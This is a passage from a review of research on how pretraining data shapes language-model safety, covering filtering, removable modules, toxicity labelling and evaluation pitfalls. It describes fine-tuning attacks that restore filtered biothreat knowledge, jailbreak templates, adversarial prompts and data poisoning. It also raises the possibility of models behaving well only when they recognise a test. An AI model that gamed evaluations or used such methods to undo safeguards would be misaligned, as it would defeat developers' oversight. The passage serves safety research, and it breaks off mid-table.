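Researchers measure how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards by trying to remove them, because tests on the unmodified assistant do not show this. They fine-tune the model on harmful or dangerous text, repeat the safety test at intervals, and record how many tokens it takes to reach the level of a model that never had the safeguard. Suppose a model trained without texts on viruses scores 27% on a virology test, and an ordinary model scores 45%. If the filtered model reaches 45% after 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, the filter would delay an attacker very little. This count is an upper bound on the tokens needed, because an attacker with better text or a better learning rate might need fewer. Researchers therefore have to try several attacks and report the lowest token count.

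A milder version of this test checks for accidental damage to safety. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants with a single pass through a set of school mathematics problems, then repeated the tests with harmful requests. This is realistic because many companies adapt open models in a similar way without meaning to make them less safe. But a model that passes may still comply with harmful requests after a little fine-tuning on harmful answers.

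### Probes on the model's activations

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict a label, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes work on both base models and assistants, and they don't require the model to answer anything.

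A high score may reflect the test material rather than the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that probes scored almost perfectly on several public safety datasets with only 32 labelled examples. In many such datasets, the words alone reveal the label. Wu and Wei built their own datasets from minimal pairs, which share all their text except the part that decides the label. For example, replacing "twenty pound" with "stage money" makes a question about printing passable twenty-pound notes harmless. They also report 1 − AUROC, the distance from a perfect score, because a rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 looks trivial but halves that distance.

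Sam and colleagues trained probes to separate safe web documents from unsafe ones, using another model's ratings as labels. Unsafe documents usually cover different subjects and use different words, so the probes may partly detect topics. Even a probe that does detect harm shows only that the information is present in the model, and a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

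### How scores can mislead

A single prompt is not enough to support a claim about a model's safety, because a small change to the prompt can reverse how the model compares with another. Tice and colleagues tried their scenarios on Llama-2 7B, an older model from Meta. It chose the misaligned action 44% of the time, but only 19% when the prompt also described it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Their own post-trained baseline chose it 35% of the time without that description and 34% with it, so Llama-2 did worse than the baseline on the first prompt and clearly better on the second.

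Small models also tend to choose an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues used four wordings of each question, presented the options in both orders, and averaged the results over the eight versions. Averaging removes the advantage of either position, but a model that always answers "A" will score exactly 50%. Their base model without extra documents scored 45%, and it had the strongest position bias of the models they compared, so some of that 45% may reflect the position of the options rather than their content. The fall to 9% with documents about well-behaved AI is easier to interpret, because a model can't score that low without responding to the content.

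Synthetic training documents can resemble the test so closely that a good score reflects familiarity with the questions. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions, but held back another 1,503 to check for this. Misaligned choices fell about as much on the held-back questions, so memorised answers probably do not explain the improvement. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and from the same kind of source. Tice and colleagues suggest that resemblance to the test may be the main reason these documents worked better than stories about kindly AI characters. Minder and colleagues ran a stronger check by testing on moral dilemmas that other researchers had written and that the training text did not target.

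Differences in capability can look like differences in safety. A model that misunderstands a request for malware may seem safer because the malware it writes works poorly. Confusion can also make a model seem less safe. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the corpus, the resulting base model scored higher on a personality test for traits such as psychopathy. They think it did not understand how an AI is supposed to behave and so answered closer to random, which on this test means choosing bad options half the time. Average scores on capability benchmarks can hide such problems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered the average of seven benchmarks by 4 points, but two of the seven, on school science and everyday physical reasoning, fell by 11 points each. It is more direct to give every model harmless two-option questions in the same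 format as the safety test. If a model can't answer those, its safety score is unlikely to reveal much about its disposition.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. This is a particular problem for experiments on pretraining data, because changing the corpus can affect whether the model recognises a test. Articles about AI safety describe how researchers test models, often with examples. A model trained on such articles may learn to behave well in general, or only to give the expected answer when a question sounds like an AI safety test, and its score on a two-option test would be the same in either case. Researchers can look for the difference by hiding the same dilemma in an ordinary task, such as a request to tidy up a company's files, and checking whether the model's choice changes. Models of a few billion parameters may be too weak for such tasks, in which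 case researchers would need larger ones.

### Differences between runs on the same data

Safety scores, like benchmark scores, vary by chance between training runs. Tice and colleagues trained one model per experimental condition, and their error bars cover only variation between the eight versions of the prompt. Sam and colleagues report variation over five seeds, but the seeds seem to affect only how the finished model samples its replies. Neither set of error bars shows how much the scores would change if the model were trained again.

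Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs, so they cite evidence that training is stable across seeds. Their main source, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), compared ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar in most runs, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low scores. If a fifth of all runs failed like this, a comparison of two single runs would include at least one failure 36% of the time. Researchers can at least spot such failures from the loss.

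Training runs with similar average scores can also disagree on individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found about 0.5. Measures of gender bias varied widely, which they attribute more to poor tests than to real differences in bias. They studied only base models, so their results don't cover refusals.

Chang and colleagues post-trained each of DataDecide's 75 largest base models twice, producing 150 assistants, and measured how often each prompt jailbroke each one. These rates had a correlation of 0.98 between two assistants built on the same base model, 0.81 between separate pretraining runs on the same corpus, and 0.78 between runs on different corpora. Which jailbreaks work therefore depends far more on the particular run than on the corpus. Of the 91 jailbreak templates they tried, the most effective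 one on a model was also the most effective on another run with the same corpus in only 27% of cases.

The corpus had a larger effect on how often a model breaks. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in the overall rate, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. When a single model's rate was used to estimate the rate for its corpus, the standard error was 3.4 points, roughly as large as the typical difference between corpora. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora with one model each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time. Repeating only the post-training takes little compute, but it does not reduce the error from variation between pretraining runs.

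A short calculation shows how many runs an experiment needs. Assume that runs on the same corpus have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 · √(2/n). A difference passes the usual 5% test if it is more than 1.96 times as large:

| Runs per arm | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that passes |
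|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 16 | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |

Tice and colleagues found that documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. With one run per arm and an assumed standard deviation of 3 points between runs, a difference of at least 6 points would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The rise looks convincing against their error bars, but those cover variation between prompts, not between runs. Four runs per arm would reduce the 16% to about 0.5%. The 36-point fall from documents about well-behaved AI is more than eight standard errors even with single runs, and would still be more than two if the true standard deviation were 10 points. Nobody has measured the standard deviation for this test at 6.9 billion parameters, but the assumed 3 points is close to what Chang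 and colleagues measured for jailbreaks at 1 billion.

Researchers can reduce some of the noise without new training runs. *Signal and Noise*, a 2025 paper on uncertainty in evaluation, averages the scores of each run's last several checkpoints before comparing runs. This smooths out fluctuations near the end of training, but it can't correct for a run whose scores have settled at an unusual level.

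### A minimum protocol

An experiment on pretraining data and safety should meet at least five conditions.

1. The arms share the same data order, apart from the documents under study. Minder and colleagues filtered harmful documents by leaving them in place and excluding them from the loss, so that every other document came at the same point in training. Matched order prevents accidental differences in what a model reads last, but it can't replace repeated runs. Chang and colleagues found that two runs with the same data order and different starting parameters were no more alike in their weaknesses than runs that shared neither.

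2. All arms go through identical post-training. A second recipe, with safety examples from a different source, shows whether the result depends on the first.

3. Several seeds per arm at a small size provide an estimate of the spread before anyone pays for a large run. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs about a fortieth of the computation of one run by Tice and colleagues, so four runs for each of two arms would cost about a fifth as much as that single run.

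4. The test includes scenarios that played no part in making the training documents. Ideally, other people write them in a different format, and the researchers fix the prompts and the scoring before they see any results.

5. Researchers measure safety, over-refusal and capability in the assistant before and after tampering, with harmless fine-tuning as well as a deliberate attack. They also test the base model, so that they can tell an effect that post-training removed from one that never existed.

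## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of the data keep it out of the model?

Dangerous knowledge is the easiest of the four kinds of safety property to trace to particular documents. Researchers can delete those documents, train a new model from scratch, and give it the same exam questions as a model trained on the full data.

### Removing documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the largest public experiments of this kind. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of some of them. They used the subject matter of WMDP's biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous information, because experts wrote those questions to be related to biological weapons but harmless.

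Their filter has two stages. To build the first, the team had a language model list the technical terms in about 15,000 research papers on the unwanted subjects. They kept 6,178 terms, leaving out those that were too common in ordinary biology papers. A program then searched the corpus for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the other documents and removed those it flagged as relevant to the unwanted subjects. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

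A developer can also skip the classifier and delete every document with two or more listed terms. This stricter version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. Adding the classifier in midtraining cut the second figure to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on four combinations, repeating a little of the remaining text so that every model saw 550 billion tokens:

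| Filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only in pretraining, classifier added in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier in pretraining, terms only in midtraining | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

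Random guessing would score 25% on either set of biothreat questions. WMDP is unusually easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer by the probability the model gave it, without showing the model the other options. Scored this way, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. Their higher multiple-choice scores may reflect leftover knowledge or skill at ruling out weak options.

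The filter might also have removed exam-like text, which would make the models worse at the format without reducing their knowledge. To check, the team fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both improved by about 2 points on the biothreat questions, so the gap stayed about the same.

The team trained only one model per combination, but all four filtered models, built on two separate pretraining runs, scored at least 6 points below the unfiltered one. The general scores are less informative. The filtered model with the largest rise in average score gained mostly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 47%. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused this gain, which probably comes from variation between single runs.

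### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 biology papers for two passes, a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this, withstanding it for more than ten times as long as models protected only by existing post-training methods. The main method they compared with filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its activations. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. Biderman and colleagues made their case for pretraining without a direct comparison like this one, which supports their case with respect to dangerous knowledge.

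The attack still took only about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly 0.2% of the processor time needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text would be harder to get than computation, because the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They also note that nobody knows how the quality of the text affects an attack's success.

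Filtering offers little protection when the user supplies the missing information. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract to answer, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

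How much this matters depends on who controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a paper could also read it without a language model. A model that explains the paper may still help a beginner, though. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could use the same weakness to control access, by connecting the model to a database of specialised biology for approved researchers and leaving it disconnected for everyone else.

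The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the biothreat questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at spotting plausible answers.

### Choosing a classifier

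Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested filtering on a wider range of topics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting such text. The method that needed the least compute counted names from a list. A second used pairs of words, like the best quality filter in DCLM. Others used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, or a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag. They also compared two models' losses on each document, assuming that a document is probably harmful if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does.

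The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some by answering harmless science questions and WMDP questions. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged). A perfect F1 score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

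The two-step filter failed. Models trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues discovered this only by training models on the filtered text. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which would make the F1 scores a poor guide for choosing a filter.

The small model alone worked best. At one threshold, filtering with it lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. This effect is modest, and the pretrained model knew little to begin with. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and natural science did not fall significantly, and results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

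### Removing tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. If the aim is to remove medical content and an article about farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, the filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They had reason to think short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages.

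Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether it belongs to the unwanted subject. They handle the flagged tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model still sees them as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees it. Removal makes some sentences harder to follow but gives the model less information about the unwanted subject.

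Models small enough for this experiment can't show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At 521 million parameters, they tested filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. At the same loss on medical text, filtering out individual tokens harmed the modelling of biology papers less than filtering out whole documents.

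To compare the effect of filtering across model sizes, the researchers calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For their largest models, it would need about 1/30 of the computation used to train the filtered model when whole documents were removed, and less than 1/7,000 when individual tokens were removed. Because they increased data in proportion to model size, computation grew with the square of the number of parameters. The document-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 20 million. Their smallest model had 61 million parameters, so the 1/7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the models they trained. There is better support for the trend that both kinds of filtering had a larger relative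 effect in larger models.

Measuring loss also favors the filter, because the filter acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained the largest models to answer questions. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly below the unfiltered model in biology, and no lower than it in other subjects. On open-ended questions about common health topics, they answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and many of their replies were repetitive or irrelevant.

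A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its pretraining data, but how well it learns depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Token removal probably helped because a model can easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one medical topic and discuss another.

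### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering deprives every user of the knowledge, including doctors and vaccine researchers. An alternative is to train on everything but store the sensitive knowledge where the developer can delete it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this by controlling which parameters learn from which text. They reserve a small share of the parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject changes only the reserved parameters. Some text labelled harmless is processed with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

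This can work even when some of the text is unlabelled. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them more than harmless text does. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it (0.7% of the unlabelled amount). A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

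They then deleted parameters to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and compared the result with models trained on filtered data. One filter dropped biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the model with deleted parameters was worse at biology than either filtered model, though the method required about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Fine-tuning restored its biology after 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for a model treated with RMU, a post-training method for erasing knowledge.

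*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. The company AE Studio developed the method, GRAM, in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, uses both the general parameters and the virology module, but updates the module more often. The developer can then include or delete each module separately.

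The natural comparison for GRAM is a separate model for each combination of subjects, trained on data filtered to match. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They tested five configurations, which took one training run with GRAM and five with filtering. Deleting a module removed its subject almost as well as never training on it, and the result held after fine-tuning. GRAM did better than the filtered models on subjects the developer wanted to keep.

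LoRA, an older technique that trains small add-ons for a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in these tests. But LoRA add-ons interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once. GRAM's modules could be combined freely, so four modules give 16 possible models. GRAM also removed more knowledge than LoRA or filtering when half of the training data had no labels.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a subject with GRAM had a larger effect relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. But larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones. This matters for safety because what a user can do with a model depends on how capable it is, not on how far it falls short of an unfiltered model. Roland and colleagues also haven't yet worked out how to post-train a GRAM model into an assistant.

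### What filtering loses and what it misses

The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. When the team added the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely relevant than not, the share removed fell from 8.4% to 0.9%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents removed by the strict filter had nothing to do with biological threats. The benchmarks would hardly measure the loss, because O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. A model that can't answer the biothreat questions will probably also be less useful to virologists.

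Some loss of ability in related subjects may be unavoidable. In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out only the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Modules reduce this problem for approved users, who can use the full model, but not for people who download an open model from which the developer has deleted the modules.

Classifiers also let some unwanted text through. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces general performance. Real errors are less random. O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story. To reduce this problem, the team had a language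 model rewrite papers in such formats. Roland and colleagues, who removed labels at random, list systematic errors as an open question for GRAM.

Opinions differ on whether missed documents matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in a corpus. It found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which would mean that a larger model trained on a larger corpus needs a more accurate filter. The trends in Rathi and Radford's and in Roland and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. Both could be right, since an attacker writes planted examples to have an effect, whereas a stray paragraph of virology may teach a model very little. Rathi and Radford also used labels from models much more capable than the ones they trained, which a developer of the most capable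 models could not do.

A more basic objection is that a capable model could work out what the filter removed, since ordinary biology and chemistry remain in the corpus and some specialised knowledge follows from them. Rathi and Radford accept that as models grow, filtering might become more effective up to a point and then less effective, as models learn from a few missed examples or from pages they find with a search tool. None of these experiments can rule this out, because the models were too small for such reasoning. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that has to derive the missing knowledge would do much of that reasoning in writing, where a monitoring system is more likely to notice it. This helps only when the developer runs the model, since nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

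### What developers say they filter

By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these statements gave precise details of what the company removed, how it did so, how much text it removed or how it checked the result. Chen and colleagues are more specific about the target, the classifiers and the effect on benchmarks in Anthropic's experiments, but they don't report the size of the models, the share of documents removed or whether Anthropic used the filter for any released version of Claude.

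Developers have disclosed even less use of removable modules. Anthropic states that it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. AE Studio, the method's other developer, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since named GRAM among the promising ways to make open models safer. Without fuller disclosure, outside researchers who find that a commercial model appears to lack some dangerous knowledge would have to fine-tune the model to tell whether the developer removed that knowledge from the data or suppressed it afterwards. Many developers don't give them the access they need to do this.

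## Does removing toxic and harmful text make a model behave more safely?

Developers remove virology papers to keep a model from learning what they contain, but they remove insults, threats and accounts of crimes to change how the model behaves. Keeping the model ignorant of such text may not help with that. A model that has never seen a racial slur is unlikely to write one unprompted, but it may also fail to recognize one in a user's message.

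### Early results with toxicity filters

In most of this research, text counts as toxic if an automatic classifier rates it as insulting, threatening, obscene or hostile to a group. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used one such classifier, Perspective API, to score the web pages in C4, a public corpus, from 0 to 1. They removed every page above a threshold, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with a model trained on the whole corpus.

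Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text when a prompt invited it. They were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Most of the filters lowered scores on question answering too, although it has little to do with toxicity:

| Pages removed | Share of corpus left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
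| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the loss of training text may explain the lower scores. But removing the least toxic 8% of pages raised the average score, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it, so the kind of text probably matters too. The model trained without the least toxic pages was also best at recognising toxicity on every dataset they tried.

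Quality filters improved most other scores but made models more likely to write toxic text, perhaps partly because quality and toxicity often occur together. Books had some of the highest quality scores of any source and also the most profanity and sexual content. Leaving books out of a second corpus, the Pile, reduced toxic output by about 6% and the ability to recognise toxicity by about 1%. Developers usually choose quality filters for their effect on benchmarks, so they could increase toxic output without noticing.

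The benefit of the toxicity filters is a little uncertain, because the same classifier selected the pages to remove and scored the models' output. If the classifier misses some kinds of hostility, they stay in the corpus and go undetected in the output.

### Labelling instead of removing

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for a way for models to learn from unwanted text without imitating it. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Their most successful method, conditional training, has five steps.

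1. Software splits each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. An automatic scorer rates each sentence, for example by the probability that it is toxic.
3. Sentences that pass a threshold get a marker meaning "good" in front of them, and the others get a marker meaning "bad". A random 1% stay unmarked, which slightly improves the model's general ability.
4. The model trains on the marked text with the usual next-token loss.
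5. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" marker at the start of the text. For toxicity and personal information, it also stops the model from producing either marker itself.

An ordinary model learns the overall distribution of sentences, which is a mixture:

p(sentence) = p(good) · p(sentence | good) + p(bad) · p(sentence | bad)

If 2% of the sentences in the pretraining data are harmful, about 2% of what the model writes without a prompt will be harmful too. Conditional training teaches the model the distributions of harmless and harmful text separately, so that software can prompt it for harmless text alone. The model still learns words, facts and grammar from the harmful sentences.

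The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering, in which they discarded the worst documents and repeated the others to keep the number of tokens the same. Filtering was first or second at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks. But it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal information and code style tasks, as measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. Conditional training matched ordinary training on language benchmarks. On programming problems, conditional training did worse than ordinary training and filtering did better.

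Neither filtering nor labelling made the models safe against a determined user. The team had another model write prompts designed to provoke unwanted output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. Models trained with either method were generally the most resistant, but their scores kept getting worse without levelling off. Labelling only the second half of the training text was less effective than labelling all of it, with a personal-information score of 0.0018 compared with 0.0013.

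### Increasing doses of toxic text

Both studies tested base models or models fine-tuned for a single task. Developers usually train a base model further to make it inoffensive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this later training works better when the pretraining data includes toxic text.

Their reasoning starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions standing for different features overlap. If v_i is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

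E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

An entanglement of 0 means a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it points in the same or exactly opposite direction as one of them. Changing an entangled feature also changes others. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They reasoned that toxicity might be rare in clean training text and therefore entangled in models trained on it.

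To test this on real text, they trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of toxicity-filtered C4. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, until the posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the tokens. They trained two models at each percentage.

Linear probes on the models' attention heads separated toxic from harmless statements slightly better when the training data was 25% 4chan than when it had none. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher, and there were more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matter most for the next step.

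This step was activation steering. The team chose 30 attention heads and, while the model was writing, shifted their activations away from the direction associated with toxicity. They measured toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. They also measured loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model:

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
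|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, taken from web text. There, the model trained on 4chan scored 14.3 for toxicity at a loss of about 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

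Steering depends directly on how well a probe can find toxicity, so it is the method most likely to benefit. The team therefore also tried ordinary post-training methods:

| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen, supervised fine-tuning | ToxiGen, preference optimisation | Web prompts, preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
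| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Preference optimisation worked much better on models trained on some 4chan text, while supervised fine-tuning gave nearly the same results with or without it. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the share of 4chan data was 10%. It rose again at larger shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

A curve that falls and then rises is called non-monotonic. This one could come from two opposing effects. Write T(d) for the toxicity of the untreated model at dose d, and e(d) for the share of it that later treatment removes. The remaining toxicity is then

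T(d) · (1 − e(d))

On ToxiGen, weak steering removed 12% of the clean model's toxicity and 67% of the toxicity of the model trained on 10% 4chan data. If the share removed rises quickly with the dose of 4chan data and then levels off, while toxicity before steering keeps rising, the toxicity that remains after steering falls and then rises. The experiment does not show why steering stops becoming more effective. A declining ability to detect toxicity is unlikely to be the reason, because the models kept getting better at detecting it as the dose increased.

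Removing all toxic text from the pretraining data can make a model's output more toxic than removing only some of it. With preference optimisation, cutting the share of toxic text from 20% to 15% reduced toxicity, but cutting it from 5% to zero raised the ToxiGen score from 33.9 to 38.9. A developer who tested only 20% and 10% would see an improvement and might carry on to zero, which was the worst share tested. The best share also depends on the post-training method, so nobody can determine it from the corpus alone. The mixing law of Ye and colleagues can't describe a curve that falls and then rises, because its exponential can only rise or only fall as one kind of text steadily replaces the rest.

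This experiment does not justify adding 4chan to a commercial model's corpus. The models trained on 10% 4chan data saw about 11% more text overall than those trained only on clean text, because the amount of clean text stayed the same. The added posts were also informal conversation, which C4 may have lacked, so harmless forum posts might have had some of the same effect. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend finding the right proportion by experiment for each model.

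Their evidence is also weaker for compliance with harmful requests than for toxic language. They attacked the models by adding automatically optimised strings to 200 requests from AdvBench. Under strong steering, the attack success rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 10% 4chan data, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors. Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, so some of its failures to comply may be due to poor writing.

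### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting harmful documents might preserve the benefit of exposure without training the model on the raw text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting with filtering and labelling to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, and used the score to decide how to treat each document.

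They kept documents that scored 0. They had a language model rewrite documents that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explanation. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They turned the most harmful documents, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.

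Finally, they inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe text, replacing or interrupting about one token in twenty. The tag lets software steer the finished model as it writes. The software keeps several possible continuations and calculates how likely each is to produce the tag next. It discards the half most likely to produce the tag and continues with the most probable of the remaining continuations.

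All the models then had post-training that included examples of refusals, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
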